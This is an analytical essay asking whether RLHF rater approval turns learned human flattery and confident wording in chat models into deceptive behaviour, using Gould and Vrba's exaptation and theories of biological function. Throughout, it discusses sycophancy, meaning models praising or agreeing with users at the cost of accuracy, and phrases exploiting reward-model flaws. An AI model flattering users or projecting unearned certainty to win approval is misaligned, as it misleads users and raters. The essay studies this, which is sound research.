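# Exaptation in RLHF: whether rater approval gives flattery and confident phrasing a deceptive function

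## How models acquire human rhetoric, and what exaptation means

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next. Chat assistants built on these models often praise the user's question, agree with the user's opinions and word their answers confidently. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, whether by flattering them, agreeing with them or giving way. Sycophancy remains common. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scored the praise in each response against the praise that the user's contribution deserved, and found excessive praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

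People flattered each other and overstated their certainty before language models existed, which suggests a two-stage explanation for why models do the same. Models first learn both habits from human text. Later training, which rewards responses that people approve of, then gives these habits a new use. Evolutionary biologists call a trait an exaptation when it is useful in a role that selection did not originally build it for. If the new use is to win approval by misleading people, a stock phrase could acquire a deceptive function without any engineer or model intending to deceive.

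### How a chat model is made

In the first phase, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's weights in small steps to make the token that came next in the text more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering anyone. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training phases, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

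*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the recipe that became standard for those later phases. The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with responses to imitate. The team used about 13,000 prompts, with answers the contractors had written. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but by training on this new text the model learns to answer questions.

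Next, the contractors acted as raters, ranking several of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that raters would probably prefer. The language model then answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model, rather than a human, scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the finished model's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

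In the comparison step, raters choose among texts that the model has already produced. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of those texts came from the model after SFT. So raters can favour an opening compliment only if the model already opens with one some of the time. They also judge whole responses, whereas SFT trains the model on a fixed text one token at a time. Lambert describes preference training, the family of methods that includes RLHF, as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Compliments and confident wording are the kind of feature it can change.

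Many developers now train models on comparisons more directly, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO takes a fixed set of response pairs and adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the response that raters preferred relative to the one they rejected. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It doesn't require a separate reward model or new answers generated for scoring. The paper shows that DPO pursues the same mathematical objective as RLHF, so the raters' choices still determine which responses training favors.

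Preference training is now only one part of what follows pretraining, though. Lambert lists it as the second of three components, after SFT and before a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards a model in domains where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. A habit in a finished chat model may therefore have nothing to do with raters.

### An opening compliment and a marker of certainty

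The first example is the compliment "Great question" at the start of an answer. Shapiro (2013), a linguist, found that the similar phrase "That's a good question" compliments the asker, forestalls harsh judgment by signaling that the answer may fall short, and keeps the conversation going, as "uh-huh" does. Wolfson (1980), in *The compliment as a social strategy*, argued more generally that compliments create or reinforce solidarity between speaker and hearer, whatever else they do. The phrase can have these effects even if the question isn't great, and listeners probably know this, since Shapiro remarks that it can annoy people because it seems so idle.

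Compliments are also highly repetitive. Manes and Wolfson (1981), in *The compliment formula*, analysed 686 of them from everyday American conversation and concluded that they follow formulas. According to Indiana University's *Compliments*, a summary of the research, five adjectives (nice, good, beautiful, pretty and great) carry about two thirds of American compliments, and three sentence patterns cover almost 80%. "That's a great question" has the same pattern as "That's a nice tie", one of the three. A text predictor should find such phrases easy. After a question in an interview transcript, a stock compliment with a handful of variants is a good bet, and a model that gives it the right probability makes smaller errors. No wish to please comes into it. (The counts describe speech, not web text, so they support this only indirectly.)

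Praise and agreement are distinct. As Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a model can contradict a user while praising them lavishly, or agree without praise. Whether praise is excessive depends on the context. In their examples, warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but look like flattery when the user is an engineer. Praise may also be accurate, as when "Great question" follows a good question.

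The other example is a confident marker, as in "The answer is certainly X". Between people, such wording carries information. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested the confidence heuristic, which holds that speakers express confidence roughly in proportion to what they know, so listeners do well to defer to the more confident speaker. In their first experiment, pairs of students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs and earned money that depended on both partners' choices. On the critical trials, one partner had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. As the heuristic predicts, good evidence made people confident, and their confidence helped to persuade their partners. A later experiment found similar effects whether partners talked face to face or typed messages, which suggests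 that the effects come mostly from the words. The typed result is relevant to chatbots because they usually communicate only in words.

Pulford and colleagues, however, restrict the heuristic to people with a common interest. They give the used-car dealer as the exception, because the customer has good reason to discount a confident promise about the car even though the dealer knows more about it. The heuristic also depends on speakers losing credibility when they are confident and wrong. In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it.

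A base model learns the wording without these supports. Encyclopedias, textbooks and exam answers are normally phrased confidently, and their authors mostly had grounds for that confidence. The model predicts such text better when it puts "certainly" where the author would have, whether or not it can then complete the claim correctly. So a base model can sound knowledgeable about a subject it knows little about, before any rater has seen its output.

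### Gould and Vrba's vocabulary

The biological term comes from the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba. In *Exaptation* (1982), they complained that their colleagues used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present role and for any feature that happens to be useful now. They reserved the word for features that promote fitness and that selection built for the role they now have. An exaptation also promotes fitness, but it arose for a different role or for none, and only later acquired its present use, a step they call co-option.

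Their best-known illustration is the feather, which they use to show how the terms work, explicitly without vouching for the history. If selection first favoured feathers because they kept small running dinosaurs warm, feathers began as an adaptation for insulation. If feathers on the forelimbs also helped the animals catch insects, they were an exaptation for that purpose. Selection for better insect-catching could then have enlarged them and arranged them along the arm, making the large arm feathers an adaptation for hunting. Those feathers later became an exaptation for flight. Another example is the African black heron, which spreads its wings over shallow water to shade the surface and see fish. Its wings look like those of related species that do not hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for shading, while the posture, which seems to have a genetic basis, is an adaptation for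 fishing.

Every step in that story starts from a feature that already had a function. Gould and Vrba thought biologists had neglected the other route, in which the feature had no function before its co-option. They took an example from Darwin. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps it through the birth canal and may be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles have the same unfused joints, and they only have to get out of an egg. The joints therefore seem to have arisen from the way skulls grow and to have become useful for mammalian birth only later.

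A co-opted feature will probably not suit its new role perfectly, so selection goes on to modify it. Gould and Vrba call these later changes secondary adaptations, and hold that one can in principle tell them apart from the original feature. Once feathers began to serve flight, a series of such changes made them more useful for it. In limbs, the order and arrangement of the bones is an exaptation for walking on land, while many later changes in shape and musculature are secondary adaptations to life there.

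Gould and Vrba write, "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects." In their usage, insulation is the function of the basic feather and flight is only an effect, while flight is the function of the later refinements. Other writers, including Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) in *Adaptation, Perfection, Function*, do not privilege the first selection pressure in this way.

In chat models, pretraining corresponds to the first round of selection and preference training to a later one. If a base model already writes "Great question" in some contexts, and preference training makes it do so more often because raters like it, that would be co-option. If training also changed how the model uses the phrase, say by attaching it to poor questions as readily as to good ones, the change would be a candidate for secondary adaptation. So would the spread of "certainly" to answers the model tends to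 get wrong. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the older habit would then have an "effect" on raters, and only the change would have a "function".

### Three claims that can fail separately

The exaptation thesis about flattery and confident phrasing has three parts: models learn this rhetoric in pretraining (origin), raters favour it (selection), and their approval gives it a new, deceptive function in place of its old one (function). The function claim depends on the selection claim, because without raters' approval nothing would confer the new function. But raters could favour the rhetoric even if it didn't come from pretraining, and a phrase could come from pretraining and win approval without deceiving anyone.

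A model could also plausibly learn flattery from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), if the people who write the example answers open them with compliments. The web text used to train recent base models also includes the output of earlier chatbots, so flattery in those models may not come from human writing. The direct evidence is how often base models flatter, how that rate changes between checkpoints during training, and whether the same internal mechanism produces flattery before and after fine-tuning. So far the behavioural results conflict. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues reported sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, and that the blogger nostalgebraist failed to reproduce the result on OpenAI's base models the same year. General theory will not settle the question either. Lambert favours the view that the later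 training phases mostly draw out what a base model already contains, but limits it to fairly light training and thinks it fits the most compute-intensive models less well.

The evidence for selection, which comes from raters' choices and reward models' scores, is more favourable, at least for agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites an analysis of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a collection of human comparisons, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of what people preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that sycophancy grows when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the high-reward responses of the model that enters preference training. A rise after training is limited evidence of selection because, as Gould and Vrba observe, a feature can spread merely by being correlated with others that contribute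 to fitness. Compliments might likewise spread because they tend to come with longer or more careful answers. Raters also may not always push models towards confidence, since Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among the faults of their finished model.

The function claim is the hardest to support. Experiments on people would have to show that the phrases leave them with a false belief, either about the answer or about the quality of their own question, and further evidence would have to show that raters chose the phrases because of that belief. Raters may instead be rewarding politeness, if they like "Great question" as a courtesy and think no better of the question for it, or information, if they trust "certainly" and are usually right to do so. The claim that a new function replaces the old one needs separate evidence, because co-option often leaves the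 old role in place. In Gould and Vrba's account, feathers took on flight in addition to insulation, and the black heron still flies with the wings it uses to shade water while fishing. Training experiments and studies of model internals can show whether a model's use of a phrase has shifted towards cases where it misleads. Whether such a shift amounts to a new function depends on the definition of function, which philosophers of biology dispute.

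## What theories of biological function say about a trait put to a new use

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The noise can help the heart's owner too, because an abnormal sound can alert a doctor to a life-threatening problem. But biologists call only the pumping the heart's function, and a theory of function should explain why. This is harder for traits put to a new use, because the effect that first spread a trait through a population may not be the one that keeps it there.

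### Effects that explain why a trait is there

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Larry Wright with reorienting the subject in the 1970s. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound, because only the pumping helps explain why hearts are there. Earlier philosophers had wanted to deduce the presence of a heart from the need for circulation, but an artificial pump would also meet that need. Wright required only that the effect help explain why the thing is there, and any other benefit counts as an accident rather than a function.

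But Wright's formula is too broad. Suppose a small rock in a fast stream would wash away if it were not propping up a larger one. Propping up the larger rock explains why the small one is there, so by Wright's formula it is the small rock's function. Ruth Millikan's theory avoids this result by limiting functions to things that descend from earlier things by some kind of copying. According to Millikan's summary in *Biofunctions*, an item has a function when certain effects of its ancestors helped their lineage survive in competition with items that lacked the relevant trait. Schwartz's *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (1999) quotes a similar definition that Karen Neander wrote for biology in particular. On her definition, the function of a part is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that contributed to the ancestors' fitness and caused natural selection to favour the genotype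 that produces the part.

Functions in this sense are called selected-effect functions. Millikan calls them "proper functions", where "proper" means "its own" and implies no approval. A part can have such a function even if it can't perform it. A deaf ear is still for hearing, because hearing made ears spread.

According to Schwartz, neither definition limits how long ago the selection happened. Without a limit, a trait could gain functions but never lose them. The eyes of blind cave animals would still have the function of seeing. If selection once favoured feathers for warmth, warmth would remain one of their functions even after selection for flight added another.

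### Recent selection and vestiges

Godfrey-Smith's remedy is the modern-history theory, on which a trait's functions are the effects that led recent natural selection to maintain it. Selection maintains a trait by continuing to remove inferior variants. If birds with defective feathers leave fewer young because they fly badly, flight is a function of feathers, whatever feathers were first good for. The theory also fits a distinction biologists already make between "evolutionary" explanations of how a trait first became established and "functional" explanations of why it persists.

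Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, defines what counts as recent by the rate at which useless traits decay. Mutation keeps producing defective versions of a trait, and if the trait is useless, selection does not remove them. An evolutionarily significant period is long enough, given the mutation rate and the population size, for a useless trait to have had the chance to decay significantly. A trait that hasn't helped its bearers by doing F for that long is a vestige relative to F. If this is true of all its past functions, it is a vestige outright. The human appendix is the usual example. Sterelny and Griffiths call it an adaptation that is no longer adaptive, because it evolved to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which humans no longer need to digest.

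On the modern-history theory, flight became a function of feathers once selection was maintaining them for flying. For Gould and Vrba, flight is still only an effect of the basic feather, however long selection has maintained feathers for that use. The two sides could agree on every fact about birds and still disagree about whether a trait gains a function when selection maintains it for a new use.

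A trait's spread doesn't prove that it has a function, and a trait can also acquire a function while it is becoming rarer. Griffiths describes a population of "Doves", animals that settle disputes by posturing and retreat from any serious attack. "Hawks", which fight, then arrive and spread because they can take resources from Doves at little risk. As Hawks multiply, they meet and injure each other more often, until the proportions settle. Selection now keeps some Doves in the population because they avoid injury, so avoiding injury is a function of Dove behaviour, even though Doves have only declined since the Hawks arrived. Griffiths offered this example in response to a version of Neander's definition of function that required the genotype to increase its share of the population.

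### What a part contributes now

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the assumption behind all these theories, that a function explains why a part is there. In his account, scientists pick a capacity of a system and explain it by the simpler capacities of its parts. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to that capacity. Feathers therefore have flight as a function as soon as they help explain how an animal flies, even in the first feathered glider. The animal doesn't have to benefit. If flying stopped helping pigeons survive, or even harmed them somewhat, Cummins would still say that a function of their wings is to enable them to fly. Wings would lose that function only if they no longer enabled flight, as in penguins and ostriches.

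One of Cummins's arguments concerns the contractile vacuole, a structure that expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, although their problem is a shortage of water. Cummins infers that the structure is present because of the organism's genetic plan, regardless of what the structure does. Millikan replies that this overlooks part of the cause. If an ancestor survived only because of a trait, the trait's effect helps explain why descendants exist to carry it.

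However, causal-role functions are very easy to assign. Griffiths points out that a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe can have the causal-role function of a one-way valve, and that the liver has the function of accommodating flukes if one is studying the capacity to die of fluke infestation. Amundson and Lauder (1994) see an advantage for anatomists in that assigning these functions requires no knowledge of the past, since it is virtually impossible to identify in retrospect how selection acted on a particular structure. Godfrey-Smith accepts both kinds of function but keeps them strictly apart, because causal-role functions help explain how a system works and the other kind helps explain why a part is there. I think that is the sensible position, but it means a claim that a trait has a new function is incomplete unless it specifies which kind.

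### Traits that persist without recent selection

The modern-history theory requires that selection acted recently, and Schwartz doubts that biologists can usually know that it did. For selection to act, the trait must vary in ways that are heritable and affect fitness, and few studies have shown all this directly. Selection for a vital trait may also reduce the variation, because genotypes that build the trait reliably despite mutations leave fewer defective offspring. Schwartz cites computer models by Andreas Wagner in which genomes evolve to suppress the effects of mutations. He also cites an experiment in which Stearns and Kawecki inserted random genetic changes into fruit flies and found that the traits most important to fitness varied least.

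Even when variants do arise, selection may remove them for some other reason. A mutation might make feathers worse for both flying and holding heat. If the chicks die of cold before they try to fly, selection has maintained normal feathers for warmth, not flight. Biologists studied a mouse gene called Syk for its role in the immune system, but most mice without the gene died during development or just after birth, apparently because it also plays a part in the development of blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain Syk for its effect on blood vessels rather than its role in immunity.

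Godfrey-Smith concedes that if traits mostly persist through inertia, many statements about their functions are false. Schwartz finds this unacceptable, because biologists could then almost never be confident that hearts are for pumping. Griffiths's definition weakens the part of the objection that concerns missing variation. His significant period is longer when variants are rare, so selection in the fairly distant past can still count as recent for a trait that resists mutation. He also counts selection that would have acted if the mutation rate had not fallen below expectation, but neither provision resolves the case of the chicks that die of cold.

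On Schwartz's own solution, the continuing-usefulness account, a trait has the function F if selection favoured it for doing F at some point, perhaps long ago, and if doing F has recently made an important contribution to its bearers' survival and reproduction. Feathers meet both conditions for flight. They are very strong for their weight, and microscopic hooklets link their parts into an airfoil. Selection must have favoured at least some of these features for flight at some time, and they plainly still help birds to fly. Establishing this function doesn't require finding out what killed the most recent defective chicks. Vestiges fail the second condition because they no longer help their bearers survive and reproduce.

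This works for feathers because their intricate structure is evidence of past selection for flight. A trait that took on a new use without changing shape offers no such evidence, so ancient selection is no easier to establish than recent selection, and Amundson and Lauder's doubts fully apply.

The second condition is also problematic because Schwartz uses the notion of a causal role to explain how a trait "contributes" to survival, and Millikan shows how loose that notion can be. About 40% of porcupine skeletons have broken or healed bones, probably from falls out of trees, and springy quills very likely save some porcupines from a fracture, but it would be odd to conclude that quills are for cushioning falls. Schwartz can reject that conclusion by also requiring that selection favoured quills for cushioning, but this reply is only as strong as the evidence about past selection.

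Millikan calls the proposal sensible, though she would also accept saying that some traits now seldom perform their functions. The philosopher Buller instead distinguishes strong from weak historical theories by the role they give to selection, and prefers the weak kind.

### What becomes of the old function

A trait co-opted for a new use may gain a new function alongside the old one, gain one that replaces it, or gain none. Darwin's account of tooth-baring, which Griffiths retells, illustrates the first two outcomes. Certain primates bared their teeth in preparation for an attack, and the behaviour later also acquired the function of expressing anger. In humans it has become purely expressive, and is vestigial with respect to attack. Replacement therefore requires the trait to gain one function and lose another, and these changes can happen far apart in time.

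Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the biologist Richard Levins to argue that a trait can have a useful effect that is not its function. In many invertebrates, warmth speeds up development and produces smaller adults. Fruit flies need to be larger in dry places to avoid losing too much moisture. In one Middle Eastern population, the cool places are the dry ones, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico, the dry places are warm, so the same physiology makes flies smaller where they need to be larger. Godfrey-Smith denies that adjusting size is a function of the Middle Eastern flies' metabolism, because the effect follows inevitably from how their bodies work. On his reading of Philip Kitcher's rival theory, it would be a function, because it helps an evolved organism meet a demand of its environment.

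The theories attach these conditions to the three outcomes:

| Theory | New function joins the old | New function replaces the old | No new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Vrba | Only in secondary adaptations, while the original feature keeps its old role | Only in secondary adaptations, once the old role no longer promotes fitness | Always, for the co-opted feature itself |
| Selected effects with no time limit | Selection has at some time favoured the trait for the new effect as well | Never | Selection has never favoured the trait for the new effect |
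| Modern history | Recent selection has maintained the trait for both effects | Recent selection has maintained it only for the new effect | Recent selection has not maintained it for the new effect |
| Continuing usefulness | Selection has at some time favoured each effect, and both still help | The same holds of the new effect, but the old one no longer helps | The new effect helps, but selection has never favoured the trait for it |
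| Causal role | The trait now contributes to both capacities | It now contributes only to the new one | It contributes nothing to the new capacity |

The modern-history theory and Schwartz's continuing-usefulness account can differ on whether a new function replaces an old one. For example, feathers might still keep a bird warm even though, for a very long time, selection has removed defective feathers only because they spoiled flight. On the modern-history theory, flight has replaced warmth as the function, whereas on Schwartz's account the feathers have both functions, because selection once favoured warmth and it still helps the bird.

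Millikan would reserve the word "exaptation" for a trait that helps another trait perform a selected-effect function without having that function itself. For example, sea turtles dig their nests with front flippers that evolved for swimming, and sea otters rest their food on their bellies while they eat. Feathers would have been exaptations for flight in this sense if new wing movements had evolved for flying and used feathers that selection was still maintaining only for warmth. Once selection began to favour the feathers themselves for flying, flight became their own function and they were no longer exaptations. Millikan thinks that a trait with a new use has probably come under such selection, so there should be fewer exaptations than Gould supposed.

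Millikan's second reason for expecting few such cases is that an apparently new function may be an old one described too narrowly. A honey bee may perform a dance that none of its ancestors performed, because nectar has never before lain in that direction. The dance still has the same function as earlier bee dances, to send other workers in the direction that corresponds to its form. Human skills could be similar. Sterelny and Griffiths describe reading as adaptive without being an adaptation, whereas Millikan suggests that its function derives from the general learning abilities that produce it.

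### Whether the word is worth keeping

Some biologists would drop the term "exaptation". Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, argues that most of evolution consists of modifying existing structures. Penguin flippers evolved from wings, which evolved from front legs. If an exaptation is any adaptation built on an earlier structure, then all adaptations are exaptations and the word distinguishes nothing. Mayer prefers the term "sequential adaptation", under which the flipper's solid, flattened, knife-edged bones are simply adaptations for swimming. Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, agree that the term is redundant as it stands. They add that most traits are under several selective pressures at once, whose importance shifts, so traits often don't switch cleanly from one use to another. In their count of evolutionary biology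 articles, use of "exaptation" declined relative to "adaptation" between 1997 and 2012.

The charge that "exaptation" is an empty term is fair when the term is used loosely, and Millikan makes it against Gould himself. It is weaker against the original definition, which counts the flattened bones of the flipper as secondary adaptations for swimming rather than exaptations. Gould and Vrba also said that the discovery of a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight.

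That leaves "exaptation" to cover only unmodified parts with a new use. Mayer's example is the kea, a New Zealand parrot that cuts through the skin of live sheep with a beak that evolved for general foraging. Mayer suspects that the kea is only behaving flexibly with a tool it already has, and would call the beak a preadaptation. Gould and Vrba wanted to replace that word because it suggests foresight. In this case, they and Mayer differ mainly over the name.

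Larson and colleagues would rather redefine "exaptation" than abandon it. They observe that historians of technology use the term successfully for cases like the radar magnetron, which became a way to heat food, and the oil drums that Trinidadian musicians turned into instruments. People chose these new uses, so it is easy to tell the original function from the later one. Larson and colleagues would therefore reserve the term for an unambiguous, intentional reassignment of function, and call everything that blind selection produces an adaptation. Under their rule, flattery that spreads because raters happen to like it would not be an exaptation unless somebody meant to give it a new use.

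Even when people do the selecting, a trait's biological function may not be the one they intended. Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who favour long tails because they falsely believe that long tails make the birds faster. As an artefact, the tail has the function of making the pigeon faster, even though it fails to do so. Its biological function must be something it really does, and Griffiths concludes that this function is to fool people into thinking the tail is useful.

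## Whether training gives a model's phrases a function, and which phase fixes it

Philosophers developed selected-effect theories of function for organisms, which reproduce. Training changes a network's weights in small steps without producing offspring, and only one version of each weight exists at any moment. If this isn't selection, no phase of training, including RLHF, can give "Great question" a selected-effect function.

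### Selection without offspring

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), the philosopher Justin Garson argues that functions don't require reproduction. Garson defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Something is differentially retained if it outlasts its rivals. The main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens, and within a few months most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept neurons that responded to both. The active synapses must have driven out the idle ones. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse's function is whatever activity made it outlast its rival, in this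 case carrying visual information.

Trial-and-error learning is closer to what happens to a chatbot. An animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever. The lever delivers food, so the animal pulls it more often. Millikan counts each pull as a copy of an earlier one. Garson thinks it may be better to say that the disposition to pull the lever has outlasted the others. In a later paper, Garson gives the example of an infant who learns that a particularly piercing cry is more likely to bring its father. RLHF is quite similar, with the reward model's score in place of the food or the father's arrival.

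Garson argues that it is arbitrary to require reproduction for a trait to have a function. The selected-effect theory is attractive because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. A theory based on differential retention does all of this too.

Critics reply that this gives functions to too many things. On a beach, soft rocks erode and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness has the function of withstanding waves. Garson at first answered that the rocks don't form a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect another's. The critics then gave the example of rocks grinding together in a tumbler, which do affect each other. Garson therefore revised the definition to require that members of a population affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Rocks in a tumbler wear each other down,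 but they don't use a common resource.

The possible openings of an answer come closer to meeting this condition. An answer has only one first sentence, so the probabilities of all its possible openings add up to one. If training makes "Great question" more likely, it makes other openings less likely. A critic could say that probability isn't a resource in Garson's sense, since nothing consumes it, but one opening can still gain probability only if others lose it, which is not true of the rocks.

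Garson's theory fits RLHF better than pretraining. In RLHF the model produces answers, and their scores determine which kinds of answer become more common. Pretraining doesn't test the model's own outputs. Each update raises the probability of the token a human author wrote, which looks more like imitation, and Garson notes that an animal can learn by imitation without anything like selection. The same applies to SFT. DPO falls in between, because raters chose one response over another, but the model in training need not have written either. Pretraining isn't clearly excluded, though, because tokens compete for probability there too, and those that match the text gain it at the expense of the others.

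Another doubt is that raters choose deliberately, which might make RLHF a form of design. The French philosopher Edmond Goblot held around 1900 that natural selection and intelligent design are two forms of one process, in which one possibility beats others because of an apparent advantage. Garson (2020) rejects this in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, arguing that "selection for an advantage" means human choice in one case and Darwinian selection in the other. Goblot's designer compares possibilities in thought before trying any, whereas raters compare responses that already exist, and no rater decides how often the finished model will pay compliments. Raters are therefore more like pigeon breeders than designers, and Garson accepts that selection can create functions when it works through minds, as some sexual selection does. A contractor who writes "Great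 question" into an example answer for SFT is closer to a designer.

One option for philosophers who insist that functions depend on reproduction is Millikan's derived function, which a thing gets from the mechanism that produces it. On this view, a synapse has no direct function, but it can inherit one from the brain's general capacity to prune synapses, which natural selection favoured. A phrase might similarly inherit a function from the training algorithm, if engineers keep and copy algorithms that produce useful models. But the phrase's function would then be to be useful in the way the algorithm is supposed to make models useful, even if raters had liked the phrase for some other reason.

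The other option is to look for literal copying, which happens to whole models. Developers save many checkpoints, discard most of them and copy one onto many machines. If they keep a checkpoint because raters enjoy its compliments, even the strictest selected-effect theory applies. But it applies only to differences between checkpoints, and most of the change in a model's habits happens during the training between one checkpoint and the next.

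### Outputs, dispositions and internal features

Training can't retain a single use of "Great question", which occurs only once, so on Garson's theory that use has a function only as an exercise of a disposition that training did retain. Millikan's theory allows the use a function of its own if it counts as a copy of earlier uses of the phrase.

The function most naturally belongs to the disposition to produce such outputs, since that disposition is what persists in trial-and-error learning. But it matters how the disposition is described, because "opens answers with a compliment" and "opens answers with a compliment when the user sounds unsure" are different dispositions. A base model might have only the broad one, and preference training might build the narrow one out of it. The new function would then belong only to the narrow disposition, which would be a secondary adaptation in Gould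 and Vrba's terms.

An internal feature (a pattern of weights or activity inside the network) can also have a function, which may differ from that of the phrase it helps produce. Suppose a base model has a feature that responds to good questions and makes compliments more likely. If preference training then linked compliments to another feature, one that responds to signs that the user wants praise, the words would stay the same but their cause would change, and counting the words alone would not reveal the change.

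For any of these bearers, the function depends on which effect explains why training kept it. In RLHF with a reward model, the immediate effect of a compliment is a higher score. Pleasing raters is only an indirect part of the explanation, because the reward model was trained on their choices. If a phrase exploited a flaw in the reward model and no rater had ever liked it, its only function would be to raise the score. DPO trains the language model directly on raters' choices.

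### What each phase contributes, according to three accounts

Philosophers who apply selected-effect functions to language models mostly want to know whether a model's internal states represent anything outside language. On teleosemantic theories, an internal state represents something partly because its function is to carry information about that thing. So these philosophers need to decide which functions a model's states get from training, and they disagree about the roles of pretraining and fine-tuning (the training phases after pretraining).

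Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, hold that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimizing the loss, which measures the model's errors during training. Configurations that reduce error are more likely to survive, just like traits that increase fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they hold that this difference doesn't matter because evolution and training both supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

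Goldstein and Levinstein are probably right about randomness. A more serious difference between training and natural selection is that only one configuration exists at each step of training. The configurations it supposedly beat never existed, and a lone configuration isn't a population on Garson's definition. Anyone defending their view would have to find the competition among outputs or among features that compete for limited room in the network.

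Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that predicting words can select for tracking the world, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Their main evidence is a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A second program, given only the model's internal activity, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This shows that the activity has a causal-role function in the finished model. It doesn't show that training retained the activity because it tracked the board, but that is a reasonable inference, since everything the model learned about Othello came from predicting moves.

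Goldstein and Levinstein say little about the later phases. In listing reasons for scepticism about language models, they remark that developers train the models to predict text "and then to tell people what they want to hear". If that were literally true, preference training would select for sycophancy, but they offer it only as a rough description.

Coelho Mollo and Millière put much more weight on fine-tuning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) they argue that a model's internal states can be about the world if they carry information about it and if selection has given them the function of carrying it. Text carries such information because people who live in the world wrote it. Their most straightforward argument for such selection is that developers fine-tune chatbots to be helpful, harmless and factually accurate. Internal states that help the model give true answers persist through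 this training because they carry information that matters to success. They are more tentative about whether training on prediction alone can give internal states this function, and find it most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games.

The argument that RLHF gives models truth-tracking functions works only to the extent that raters reward truth. Developers may ask for accuracy in their written instructions, but the raters' choices shape the model. If raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the same reasoning implies that internal states that track the user's opinions, which are also part of the world, persist because they carry information about what the user would like to hear. The argument therefore supports a flattery function equally well, and which function a given state has depends on what raters rewarded.

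In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts that either pretraining or fine-tuning gives a model's internal states functions directed at the world. Suppose developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing. The model would probably predict that language very well, so success at prediction doesn't show that a model has functions involving anything beyond words. Grindrod also thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning, a marginal procedure, made the difference between states that mean something and states that don't, since GPT-3 was already impressive without it.

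Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has since become more central to what models can do. But even if it were still marginal, that wouldn't rule out its giving a compliment a function. Grindrod's point is about where the model's general abilities come from. Raters could be the reason the model now opens a third of its answers with praise even if they didn't teach it English.

### What a compliment was for before RLHF

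RLHF can give a compliment a new function only if the compliment's effect on raters differs from any function it had before. The obvious candidate for the old function is the one compliments have among people. Grindrod, who thinks a model's words can be meaningful even if its internal states aren't, relies here on Millikan's theory of language. According to Millikan, a word or phrase stays in use because speakers and hearers both benefit from the response it produces. She calls this its stabilizing function. For a compliment, it would presumably be something like the solidarity Wolfson described.

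Grindrod argues that a model's outputs can belong to the same lineage as human speech and so inherit its functions. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the usual function of those words doesn't explain why they are there. A language model, by contrast, was trained on a huge record of people using words for their usual purposes. The factors that led people to say "That's a great question" therefore help explain why the model produces it. Grindrod concedes that the function explains a model's words differently than it explains a human speaker's.

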